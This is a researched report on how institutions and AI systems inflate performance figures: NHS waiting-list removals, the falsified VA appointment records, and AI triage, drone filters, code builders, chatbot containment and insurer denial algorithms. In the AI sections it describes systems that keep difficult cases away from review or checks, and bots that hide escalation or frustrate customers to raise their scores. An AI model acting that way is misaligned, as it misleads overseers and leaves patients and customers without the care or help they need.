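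Hospitals could also avoid a readmission by sending a returning patient home from the emergency department. Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, looked for this in 1.9 million return visits in California, Florida and New York. Among patients whose first stay was for a targeted condition, the share readmitted from the emergency department fell from 65.8% to 64.8% after penalties began. For other patients it stayed at 59.4%.

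The researchers then looked at returning patients with four illnesses for which hospitals almost always admit people. Admissions fell for heart failure but did not change significantly for blood poisoning, heart attacks or strokes. This is fairly reassuring, because doctors can treat some heart failure without admitting the patient, while sending home a patient with one of the other three would be much harder to defend. The study does not show whether the heart failure patients who went home did worse.

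### England's waiting list and its missing cases

England's waiting list covers planned hospital care, such as hip operations and specialist appointments. It counts cases, so a person waiting for two specialists appears twice. The long-standing target is for 92% of cases to have waited less than 18 weeks, which hospitals last met in 2016. The government set an interim target of 65% for March 2026.

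The list shrinks when cases leave it faster than new ones join, and hospitals report both flows. The reported flows do not fully explain its size, however. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals*, an explanatory note by the body that runs the health service, defines the gap with a balancing equation:

unreported removals = list at the start + new cases − completed cases − list at the end.

The health minister Karin Smyth (2026) gave the totals for the financial year 2025/26 in a parliamentary answer, *NHS: Waiting Lists*. Of the 21.8 million cases that left the list, hospitals reported 18.6 million as completed, and the remaining 3.18 million, or 14.6%, were unreported removals. The list fell by about 312,000 during the year, so about 21.5 million new cases must have joined it.

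Because the figure is a remainder, it includes everything the other three numbers miss, as well as any errors in them. NHS England lists several ordinary causes. For example, a hospital may discover in June that a patient started treatment in March. Its June report can include only June's completions, so the case disappears from the list without appearing among the completed cases. Hospitals also delete duplicates, return referrals they cannot accept, and remove patients who miss a first appointment.

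Some referrals may disappear because of software, without anyone trying to improve a figure. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025), an analysis for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, describes an electronic list of referrals that have no appointment yet. The system drops a referral from this list if nobody acts on it for 180 days. Watson and Fisher could not establish whether these cases become unreported removals or never enter the official statistics. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has since treated the problem as a risk to patients, and its report *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026) examines how patients "drop off" the referral system's worklists.

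### Paying hospitals to check the list

Other removals come from *validation*, in which staff look for patients who should no longer be on the list, for example because they have recovered, moved abroad or paid for private treatment. Accurate lists help everyone who is still waiting. NHS England's guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital returns a patient to the family doctor.

In 2025/26 the government also paid hospitals for this work. They received £33 for each "clock stop", the event that ends a patient's wait, above an agreed baseline, according to Smyth's answer in *Surgery: Waiting Lists* (2026). HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, had reported in January 2025 that such payments could be "wide open to gaming". Hospitals earn the fee for taking a case off the list but not for confirming that a patient still needs care.

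The payments came to £32.5 million over the year. If the rate was always £33 per case, they covered about 986,000 additional clock stops. Subtracting these from the 3.18 million unreported removals would be wrong, because a hospital that records a clock stop in time reports it as a completed case. Some of the cases that validation removed are therefore among the 18.6 million completed ones, but nobody has published how many.

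The Department of Health and Social Care does not hold that number centrally. It estimated only that a validation drive from April to June 2025 led to around 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier. The Conservative MP Stuart Andrew sent the statistics regulator a list of MPs' questions on the subject, *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). He classed 4 of the 26 attempts as answered, 14 as partly answered and 8 as unanswered. This is an opposition politician's scoring, but the list links to the official record of the questions. The missing information includes how many patients hospitals removed by mistake and later put back.

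### The target month

The health service met its interim target. NHS England's *"Huge moment" as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) reported that 65.3% of cases had waited less than 18 weeks at the end of March. It attributed the progress to 506,000 more patients starting treatment or completing care than in the year before.

Unreported removals also jumped in March, from about 262,000 in February to about 352,000. They made up 17.1% of all removals that month, the highest share since February 2024, according to an analysis in Newswav's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients*. Experts told the trade journal HSJ that a "record" spike in these removals drove the "majority of the improvement" in March (*Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*).

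The hospitals met the target by only 0.3 percentage points. On a list of about 7 million cases, about 32,000 more waits of over 18 weeks would have eliminated that margin. Unreported removals rose by about 90,000 between February and March. If slightly more than a third of that increase consisted of long waits that would otherwise have stayed on the list, the hospitals would have missed the target without those removals. That seems quite possible, but the published figures don't show how long the removed patients had waited or whether they still needed care.

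A late burst of treatment could also explain the March result. Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) noted that 70% of the progress since April 2025 came in the last two months, with £120 million of extra short-term funding. The list grew again in April (Nuffield Trust, *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'*, 2026), and in September RCS England (2026), the surgeons' professional body, found that waits of more than a year had risen for four months in a row, to over 17% above their March level. Either explanation could account for this reversal, because hospitals can't keep up emergency spending indefinitely and can delete an outdated entry only once.

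Such removals also spiked in November 2025, months before the deadline, and not only in March. The broadcaster LBC reported about 346,300 in November, up from about 264,000 in October.

### The critics and NHS England

Watson and Fisher note that hospitals reported completing 86 cases for every 100 new ones in May 2025. The list should therefore have grown, yet it had been level or falling since September 2023. Unreported removals, which averaged about 245,000 a month over two years, accounted for the difference. They conclude that reported care cannot by itself explain the fall and that the list is a "misleading indicator" of how the health service is coping with demand.

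The Health Foundation, another think tank, found the same when it studied a government programme that sent teams of leading clinicians to 20 hospital trusts. Healthcare Management's *Think tank* reports that, for every 100 cases on their lists, trusts outside the programme added 276.6, completed 236.2 and removed 41.7 for other reasons, so their lists shrank by 1.3%. Trusts in the programme completed about 13 fewer cases per 100, but their lists shrank by more than 5% because they received about 20 fewer referrals. In both groups, the lists would have grown without these unreported removals.

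NHS England replies that these removals are not new. Between 2015 and the pandemic, when the list was growing, they averaged 281,000 a month, or 17% of all removals. Both figures are now lower. The share has averaged 14% since 2021, and the number averaged about 265,000 a month in 2025/26.

NHS England also argues that most of the patients received some care. It linked waiting-list records with hospital activity and found that at least 73% of unreported removals in 2025 involved an outpatient visit or a hospital admission, compared with at least 87% of completed cases. The true shares are probably higher because the analysis leaves out scans and cannot match every visit to a case. But the 73% does not show that patients received the treatment they were waiting for, since it would include someone who saw a specialist once and was then removed from the list while waiting for an operation. If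 the same share holds for 2025/26, at most about 860,000 removals involved neither a visit nor an admission, and these include duplicates and people who never came.

The recorded reasons are more informative but cover few cases. Where hospitals had entered a valid reason, 49% of unreported removals in 2025 were for patients who had started treatment, compared with 50% of completed cases. Another 11% were for patients who had missed their first appointment, compared with 1% of completed cases. These percentages come from 113,000 records, less than 4% of a year's unreported removals. Hospitals that record a reason may also keep better records overall, so the remaining 96% could look different. In *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS 'sprint'*, the Nuffield Trust welcomed the breakdown as a step towards transparency but pointed out that it is a snapshot of only some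 patients.

In the same figures, only half of the completed cases with a recorded reason ended because treatment had started. The others can include patients who declined treatment, whose doctors decided against it or who died while waiting. Smyth's answer lists 77,874 removals in 2025 for patients who died before treatment, many from unrelated causes. People on both sides of the argument often assume that a completed case means the patient was treated and an unreported removal means the patient was not, and these figures weaken that assumption.

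Some removals are probably mistakes. The King's Fund's *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes* warns that hospitals may remove people for not answering letters they never received. It cites a finding that 20% of people had received an appointment invitation after the appointment date. Removing a patient in this way reduces the number waiting by one, just as a recovery would.

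### How much of the fall do removals explain?

Published estimates range from about 15% of the fall to more than all of it. Most of the disagreement arises because the estimates compare different things.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Unreported removals as a share of all cases leaving the list, 2025/26 | 14.6% |
| Extra removals as a share of the extra cases leaving the list | 17% (Sky News), about 20% (the department) |
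| Extra removals as a share of the turnaround from a growing list to a shrinking one | About 30% |
| Extra removals as a share of the fall itself | About 67% |
| No unreported removals at all, 2025/26 | The list would have grown by about 2.9 million |

The middle rows rely mainly on Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, which compared the Labour government's first 18 months with the 18 months before. The list grew by more than 400,000 in the earlier period and fell by 330,000 in the later one. It would have fallen by only 110,000 if unreported removals had stayed at their earlier level. The extra removals therefore account for 220,000 cases, two-thirds of the fall and about 30% of the 730,000 turnaround.

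Sky News nevertheless attributes 17% of the improvement to removals and 83% to clinical activity. Its figures are consistent if the 17% is a share of the additional cases that left the list. About 1.3 million more cases would then have left than in the earlier period, including the 220,000 extra removals, and more than half a million additional referrals would have offset part of the gain. The extra removals equal 17% of that 1.3 million and 67% of the net fall.

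The health department made a similar comparison in Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*, saying that hospitals were completing 55,000 more cases a month than a year earlier, while removals had risen by 13,500 a month. The rise in removals is about 20% of the combined increase. The same article says the department accepted that unreported removals caused 15% of the reduction in the list. This appears to confuse their share of the reduction with their share of all cases leaving the list, which is roughly 15% and would be about the same if the list were growing.

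Every year has had some unreported removals, because avoiding them would require hospitals to record every completion on time and never find a duplicate. Critics are right that the list would have grown without these removals, but the same is true of many earlier years, so this doesn't explain why the list began to fall when it did.

Comparing removals with their previous level is the best way to judge the recent push. By that standard, extra removals explain a large part of the fall in the list and a much smaller part of the increase in cases leaving it. But the result depends on the baseline. Monthly removals in 2025/26 were below the pre-pandemic average, so against that baseline there were no extra removals. All these calculations also assume that unreported removals were not patients receiving care. If about half of the extra removals were treated patients whom hospitals had recorded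 late, the share due to list-cleaning alone would be correspondingly lower.

### The regulator's findings

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which is independent of the health service, examined the figures twice in 2026. In March, its *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026) concluded that they still met the code. It also found that users could not tell how large the problem of unreported removals was or what NHS England was doing about it. The regulator asked for more information by April, and NHS England responded with its explanatory note and a national series of monthly figures.

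In July the Office for Statistics Regulation replied to Andrew's letter. It said that the statistics did not yet clearly separate treated patients from those hospitals had removed without treatment, and that they did not identify patients who later returned to the list. It praised NHS England's progress but said both NHS England and the department should be more open about why cases end.

These findings do not establish whether any manipulation took place. The figures can meet the code because they measure what their designers intended, performance against the 18-week standard. Ministers and critics now use them to argue about why the list is falling, and for this the reason for each removal matters as much as the total.

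### Evidence of intent

The best evidence in routine records that a rule changed behaviour is an abrupt difference at its limit. A patient who returns to hospital after 29 days is medically much like one who returns after 31, but only the first can count as a readmission. Wright and colleagues cite a study of heart failure patients which found that hospitals that had escaped penalties used observation significantly more often just before the 30-day limit than just after it. Neither audits nor medical progress would produce a change on that day. The result covers one condition and one group of hospitals, so it is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that penalties did little to drive the national increase.

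A spike at a time limit is weaker evidence, because hurried but honest transfers also produce one. Rounding to exactly six hours is harder to explain innocently, but it does not show who wanted the false time. In New Zealand that information came from interviews in which staff described gaming without being asked about it, while talking about the target in general. This makes their accounts more credible, although others may have known of the gaming and said nothing. Similarly, it took whistleblowers and investigators to expose the falsified waiting lists at American veterans' hospitals.

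England's published waiting-list totals contain no comparable limit for individual patients, and the timing of the March spike fits both honest and dishonest motives. Even an honest manager has good reason to remove obsolete entries when there is a deadline and a payment of £33 per case. Better evidence would be the number of removed patients who still needed treatment, and whether removals rose most among cases just over 18 weeks or at hospitals just short of their target. NHS England can already follow individual records after a removal, so it could investigate all of these.

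Even then, a low error rate would not rule out gaming. A hospital could raise its 18-week score by looking for obsolete entries only among its long waits. Every removal would be correct, but the obsolete entries among the short waits would stay on the list and count as patients waiting less than 18 weeks.

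## AI triage and filtering in use

Hospitals, companies and insurers use AI to decide which cases a person or another system will examine. Some arrangements reward the AI's operator when a difficult case never reaches a check. In others, a missed case benefits no one but would still go unnoticed.

### Breast and eye screening

Most European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. AI triage software first gives each image a risk score, and in some designs no radiologist reads the images with the lowest scores. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations. In most of the triage studies, the software cut the number of initial readings by 44% to 70%. Triage also reduced the number of women called back for further tests by 11%, while the number of cancers found stayed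 about the same.

Only seven of the 13 studies checked a cancer registry for women with negative results, which would show cancers diagnosed after a normal screening. The other six counted only the cancers that screening had found. Sossavi and colleagues call this verification bias the main limitation of the evidence. They also write that 11 of the studies followed every examination to its final diagnosis, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of seven.

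The missing follow-up matters more for live use than for most of these studies, which simulated triage on old images that radiologists had already read. Suppose radiologists find 50 cancers in 10,000 images, and ten more appear before the next screening. Software dismisses half the images, including those of one woman whose cancer the radiologists found and six whose cancers appeared later. In a simulation, the old readings reveal the one lost cancer, so the study compares 49 cancers found with triage to 50 without it. In live use nobody reads the dismissed images, and without a registry the programme would not learn of any of the seven cancers among them.

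The close agreement between the triage studies also arose partly because the researchers set the software's thresholds to preserve each programme's earlier detection rate. The best result came from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial in which screening with AI found 244 cancers among 39,996 women, compared with 203 among 40,024 without it. But at least one radiologist read every image, so the trial doesn't show that leaving images unread is safe.

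The six studies without registry data did not measure diversion, and nothing suggests that anyone gained from the missing measurement. A programme that judged its software by reading time saved would reward diversion, because leaving an image unread saves the same time whether or not it shows a cancer.

When few patients are ill, even a handful of missing diagnoses can change the result. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, tested DAIRET, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, at a hospital in Lodi, Italy. It flagged 271 of 1,051 patients, including all 25 who needed a specialist, so its measured sensitivity was 100%. But the 1,051 leave out 33 patients for whom the hospital had no complete report from an ophthalmologist, and DAIRET had cleared 15 of them. If m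 of those 15 needed a specialist, the sensitivity was

25 / (25 + m).

That gives 96.2% for one missed patient, 92.6% for two, 89.3% for three and 62.5% for all 15. The 15 were only 1.4% of the patients DAIRET assessed, but the formula compares them only with the 25 who were ill.

It seems unlikely that DAIRET missed three patients. None of the 780 cleared patients with a complete report needed a specialist. Two of the 15 without a complete report had eye disease of unrecorded severity, but the disease was mild in all 75 cleared patients for whom the ophthalmologist graded it. The small number of ill patients creates more uncertainty. Even with no missing reports, the 95% confidence interval would reach down to 86.3%. The sample also contained no severe cases, because patients with a known diagnosis were already seeing specialists and did not enter the screening. The result therefore provides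 little evidence of how well DAIRET detects severe disease.

The ophthalmologist didn't know DAIRET's verdicts, so an attempt to protect DAIRET's score can't explain the missing reports. This is another case of unmeasured diversion, and a small one. The diversion would grow if the hospital used DAIRET as a gate, because specialists would no longer see the 74% of patients it clears. A later evaluation would then lack a diagnosis for hundreds of cleared patients instead of 15, unless the hospital still sent some of them to a specialist.

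### A drone that transmits only its findings

A drone with a weak radio link can't send video, but onboard software can analyse the video and transmit a short report when it finds something. The ratio of recorded to transmitted data seems a natural measure of success. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, tested such a system over a car park where people had staged events for it to find.

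On a drone flight with four staged events, the system reported one and reduced the data by a factor of 41,977. On a flight with none, it correctly reported nothing and reduced the data by a factor of 155,830. The single report took up 23,520 of the 38,736 bits sent on the first flight. If the system had missed that event too but sent everything else, the factor would have risen to about 107,000.

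Venkat and Anjali later corrected an error in how the software measured speed, and the corrected version no longer reported even that event. Across four flights it reported one of seven staged events, with no false alarms. Five of the six misses came from two flights on which the software never gathered enough observations to learn what was normal for the scene, so it could not have reported them. The drone still sent regular signals confirming that the link worked, so an operator would have seen the same thing as during a flight on which nothing happened.

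A detailed log from the earlier version shows where the first flight's three missed events stopped:

- The software never managed to follow two people staging a handover, so no later stage received them.
- A pickup truck failed the gate, which passes on only objects in unusual places. The truck stood in the same spot for the whole flight, and the software learned from its presence that vehicles were normal there.
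- A dark car passed the gate, but its evidence score peaked at 3.19, short of the 3.81 needed for a report.

The gate also stops examining an object once the evidence against it is strong enough, so an early mistake can prevent its own correction.

The study shows that data reduction would be a dangerous target, because every missed event increases it. Nobody trained or tuned this system to maximise data reduction, so the study doesn't show a gate learning to hide events. The researchers could count the misses only because they had staged the events, and seven events are too few to estimate a detection rate.

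### Untested software builds

An evaluator can also mistakenly reward a stage for keeping items away from later checks. Digibee, a Brazilian company, sells a platform for connecting business systems, and its AI "builders" write the connecting programs. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) compared the company's old builder with a new one. The old builder first submits a program to a validator, which looks for formal errors, and runs a test only if the validator accepts the program.

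In the October comparison, none of the old builder's 13 failed programs passed the validator, so none were tested. Two of the new builder's five failures occurred in tests. The table counts the other three as untested, which is an assumption.

| | Old builder | New builder |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | 65 | 119 |
| Failed builds | 13 | 5 |
| Success rate among tested builds | 100% | 98% |
| Success rate among all builds | 80% | 96% |

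Averaging over only the tested builds favours the builder that stops earlier, and here it reverses the ranking. Chaves and colleagues counted untested builds as failures, but the defects they list finding in their own measuring tools include a mean taken over only the tested cases.

Counting every untested build as a failure can understate a builder's success rate, because the validator sometimes rejected correct programs. The researchers found that seven of the old builder's untested programs were valid, and five of those worked when run. Counting those five as successes raises the old builder's success rate from 80% to 88%. In a second comparison in November, after developers had given the old builder more correction attempts, both builders passed nearly every case and the researchers found no clear difference between them.

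Skipping the test saves time when a program really is invalid, and the old builder did not skip it to improve its score. But skipping would still have raised the score if the average had been computed carelessly.

### Containment in customer service

Companies often judge a customer-service bot by its *containment rate*, the share of contacts it closes without a human. In an example from LiveChatAI's *Chatbot Containment Rate in 2026*, a bot handles 1,000 conversations and hands 250 to staff, so its rate is 75%. LiveChatAI adds that most analytics tools count a conversation as contained even if the customer asks a question, ignores the answer and closes the window.

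A customer who leaves a chatbot conversation without reaching a human may have found the answer or given up. Suppose 750 of 1,000 conversations are contained, and 150 of those ended because the customer gave up. The containment rate is 75% if those 150 count as successes, 71% if the company leaves them out and 60% if they count as failures. Decagon's *What is chatbot containment rate* gives a stricter definition, which requires that the customer either confirms the problem is solved or contacts no human for a set period, typically 24 hours. This excludes a customer who phones the same evening, but still counts one who gives up and tries again two days later or never returns.

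Fini's *Chatbot Containment Rate* warns that a bot can inflate the figure by hiding the escalation button, trapping customers in repetitive loops or frustrating them until they give up. All three companies sell such bots. Their pages are useful evidence of how the industry defines containment, but not of how often anyone games it. Under the loose definition, diverting customers raises the score, because a customer who gives up counts as much as one who got help.

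*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence about contained chats from a field experiment with 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose some of the workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard enquiries. An algorithm passed a chat to the worker when the question exceeded the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated (an emotional escalation). Workers could also step in unprompted.

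In the table, 11,069 chats that the agent began are compared with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Ratings run from one to five.

| Type of escalation | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
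| Emotional | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the worker | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| None | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

A containment rate would count every chat in the last row as a success. Those chats took about a third of the usual time, and customers came back no more often, but they rated the chats almost a full point lower. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the agent communicated, since the rate of repeat contacts doesn't suggest that it solved fewer problems. That is plausible, but repeat contacts could miss unsolved problems, because customers who give up for good don't come back either.

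Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it did not randomize the type of escalation. An emotional escalation involves a customer who is already upset, while the customer in the matched chat may have been calm. Some of the 0.93-point drop therefore probably reflects differences between the customers rather than how well workers handled them. For chats without an escalation, selection should instead raise ratings, because neither the algorithm nor the worker had seen a reason to step in, so their low ratings are more striking.

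Ratings fell by 0.41 points across all enquiries that the agent was allowed to handle, and this comparison does rest on random assignment. These enquiries were only 5.8% of the total, and ratings for the rest rose slightly, apparently because workers had more attention to spare for them. The average over all chats showed no significant change, so a manager who watched only that figure would have missed the decline. Customers rated only 17% of chats. If that share held for the 954 emotional escalations, the result for them is based on about 160 ratings.

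After emotional escalations, workers replied more slowly and wrote fewer messages than after other escalations. The algorithm tended to escalate these chats late, and the researchers suspect that workers saw little chance of rescuing them. Pay may also have contributed. For enquiries open to the agent, workers earned the same per chat whether they or the agent resolved it, and the study mentions a quality bonus only for other enquiries. But the same terms applied to technical escalations, where workers tried harder, so pay alone can't explain the difference. Alibaba did not pay workers extra for leaving a chat to the agent, although doing so took less of their time. It also tracked repeat contacts and ratings for contained chats, so diversion was at most weakly rewarded and was partly measured.

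### Insurance denials that few patients appeal

Medicare Advantage plans are a private alternative to ordinary Medicare, and the government pays insurers a fixed amount for each member. For many expensive treatments, the insurer must agree in advance that the care is necessary, a step known as prior authorisation. The insurer usually reviews a refusal only if the patient or doctor appeals.

The health-policy research organisation KFF gives the fullest figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Its *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer but narrower data for 2025. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines requests for short-term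 care in nursing facilities.

| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All insurers, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Six largest insurers, non-urgent requests, 2025 | 12% | Not available | 67% |
| Nursing facilities, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't establish a trend, because the 2025 figure covers fewer insurers. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so a reported reversal rate of 0% can mean that they rejected every appeal or that nobody appealed.

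In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials and won at least partly in about 380,000 cases. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, so if every denial had been appealed, insurers could have reversed anywhere from 9% to 98% of them.

The 80.7% reversal rate for appealed denials is a poor guide to the 3.6 million denials that were not appealed. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but frail patients without help may accept a wrong decision. KFF notes that a reversal can also mean the first request lacked documents. Reversal rates also vary by type of care. According to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals.

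The appeals process may raise the reversal rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this encourages insurers to examine appeals closely. Automatic review also gives insurers a reason to concede doubtful cases, because a denial they reverse never reaches the independent reviewer.

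Insurers have a financial reason to deny care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives $16,000 as the average Medicare payment for a nursing-facility stay in 2023. At the appeal and reversal rates in the table, about 17% of such denials end in approval. If an insurer paid that much for a stay, it would save about $13,300 per denial on average, minus the cost of any cheaper care it approved instead. The insurer gains whether or not the denial was correct, and in most cases nobody reviews it.

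Denial rates also depend on which services insurers require prior approval for. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance denied 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they almost always approve, which raises the denial rate among the remaining requests.

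### The disputed part of the algorithms

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the most detailed account of how insurers use algorithms. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the review process. In early 2021 it tested an automated model that sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials resulted from evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

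The report also describes a December 2022 meeting at which a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct doubtful denials before anyone appealed, or to deny care mainly where it expected no appeal. The second use would be the plainest form of diversion. The meeting does not show which use the company intended, or that it ever used such a system to make decisions.

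The documents show a financial motive more directly at CVS, another of the three insurers. The company tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should deny. CVS also put aside a plan to require fewer authorisations because the lost savings would have been too large.

Much of the dispute concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose algorithm, nH Predict, helps determine what care a patient needs after leaving hospital. A November 2023 lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth improperly relied on it to decide claims, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The insurers said that predictive tools did not have the final say over denials, according to a letter to UnitedHealthcare from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025), who had led the inquiry. Even if a person has the final say, a reviewer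 under time pressure may simply accept what the software recommends. The subcommittee warns of this risk in its report, but also calls the denials troubling whether they came from software or human judgement.

The inspector general reported that naviHealth handled half of all nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that decided requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal, and Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports a 99.7% reversal rate for UnitedHealth's own plans. A faulty algorithm, strict instructions to staff, poor training or a different mix of patients could each produce these figures.

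None of these sources compares similar requests decided with and without an algorithm. They show that insurers gain financially from denials that nobody appeals, but not how many of those denials the algorithms caused. HHS OIG has recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. Those records would at least make it possible to compare naviHealth's decisions with other reviewers' decisions for the same type of care.

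## Investigations and audits: veterans' appointments, crime records and scam advertisements

Investigators who can read internal messages and question staff sometimes find out what routine data leave open: who gave an instruction, and why.

### How Phoenix kept veterans off the waiting list

In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died waiting for appointments at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Phoenix. The department's inspector general investigated and published the results in *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

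A new patient's official wait began when a clerk created an appointment or, if none was free, added the patient to an electronic waiting list. Until then, the wait did not appear in the statistics. In April 2014 the list held about 1,400 veterans, but investigators found over 3,500 others who were waiting without being on it. Some belonged to more than one of these groups:

- About 1,800 had asked for an appointment when they enrolled. The software put their names in a report that the scheduling department didn't use, and its supervisors said they had not known the report existed.
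- About 600 had phoned a helpline whose staff could no longer book appointments. The staff printed each caller's details and left them for colleagues to collect.
- Another 307 had referrals to primary care, many from the emergency department, that were still waiting for a clerk to act.
- The hospital had closed the referrals of 339 urology patients, at a time when it had only two urologists, without first working out how they would get care.

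Clerks destroyed the helpline printouts after entering the names, because the pages contained personal information. Investigators therefore couldn't tell how long earlier callers had waited or whether clerks had entered all their names.

In 2013 the hospital's director set a goal of seeing more than 40% of new patients within 14 days after a clerk created their appointment. Time on the waiting list before then did not count towards the goal. One clerk later told investigators that she was not allowed to take veterans off the list unless she could find them an appointment within two weeks.

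In an email in February 2014, the chief of primary care questioned how half of new patients could be getting appointments within 14 days. The waiting list had over 1,000 names, and clerks were supposed to use it only when no appointment was free within 90 days. He thought that clerks were either holding patients back until an early appointment came up or so far behind that they were filling only the soonest appointments. The scheduling department denied the first explanation, so he favoured the second.

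He also explained that the figure had recently dropped from 50% to 35% because clerks were clearing the list more efficiently. If the number of early appointments stayed the same, adding 43 later appointments for every 100 already booked would produce that drop. The hospital's score fell because more patients were getting appointments. When a doctor at another VA hospital asked how Phoenix had cut its waits, the chief of primary care wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

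Another measure was the number of days until a doctor's third free appointment, which falls when fewer appointments are booked. It fell from 111 days to about 18 between February and May 2013, while clerks were holding requests instead of booking them. In August it reached 12 days, while about 1,200 veterans were on the waiting list.

The inspector general checked the director's claims against samples of patient records, using the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care.

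| Measure | Director's claim | Inspector general's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |
| New primary care patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |

The director presented the August figure as the result for the whole financial year, but the estimate for the full year was 13%. Even these estimates may be too favourable, because they cover only completed appointments and leave out everyone still waiting.

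### Pay and harm

The director cited the improved waits in a self-assessment and received a 1.5% pay rise and an award of $8,495. The department later withdrew both. Part of the primary care doctors' performance pay also depended on the wait for the third available appointment.

A later criminal investigation with the FBI, described in VA OIG's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), concluded that waiting times played a minimal role in managers' appraisals and bonuses. Waiting times accounted for about 10% of the director's rating in 2012 and 8% in 2013, so bonuses are a weak explanation for what clerks did. Several clerks instead said they feared discipline if they left long waits on a report they had to print every day.

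To assess harm, the inspector general's staff examined the records of 3,409 patients, including 40 who had died while on the official list. They found 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. Another 17 had received poor care unrelated to delays, and 14 of them had died. The inspector general could not conclude that a lack of timely care had caused the deaths.

In one case, an emergency doctor asked for a follow-up within a week of 28 September 2013. The patient died on 30 November, and the hospital phoned the family on 6 December to arrange the appointment. After the inspector general's interim report, the department set out to contact 2,881 waiting veterans. Eleven needed crisis or emergency services, and 146 asked for an appointment within seven days.

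### What schedulers said about their instructions

For existing patients, the official wait ran from the date the patient wanted, called the "desired date", to the date of the appointment. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors, 30 told the inspector general that they based the desired date on what was available. A clerk would find a free appointment, ask whether it suited the patient and then enter its date as the desired date, which produced a wait of zero. Eleven staff said they "fixed" long waits, or had been told to, by booking the same appointment again with a later desired date. Both practices kept patients in the official check but recorded false waits for them.

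The practice also occurred outside Phoenix. The department interviewed more than 3,700 staff in its own national audit in spring 2014. Thirteen percent of the schedulers said someone had instructed them to enter a different date from the one the patient had requested.

The investigation with the FBI shows why such an answer doesn't establish fraud. Thirteen Phoenix schedulers admitted knowingly altering dates, and all said that supervisors had told them to. They implicated six supervisors. One had died, and the other five denied intentionally giving improper instructions. One of those five believed that if a veteran turned down several early appointments, the date the veteran finally accepted was the desired date, so she told clerks to correct those entries but leave genuine waits alone. This broke the rules, but she thought it made the figures more accurate.

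Some instructions were in writing. In November 2012 a department chief emailed doctors telling them to choose a new date if a clerk could find no appointment within two weeks of the one they had chosen. Another chief passed this on with the comment, "The metric has to be met." The first chief told investigators that he had believed this was the correct procedure and would not have emailed the whole department if he had thought it was gaming. His defence is believable, and it means that a large organisation can falsify its figures openly while many of those involved think they are following the rules.

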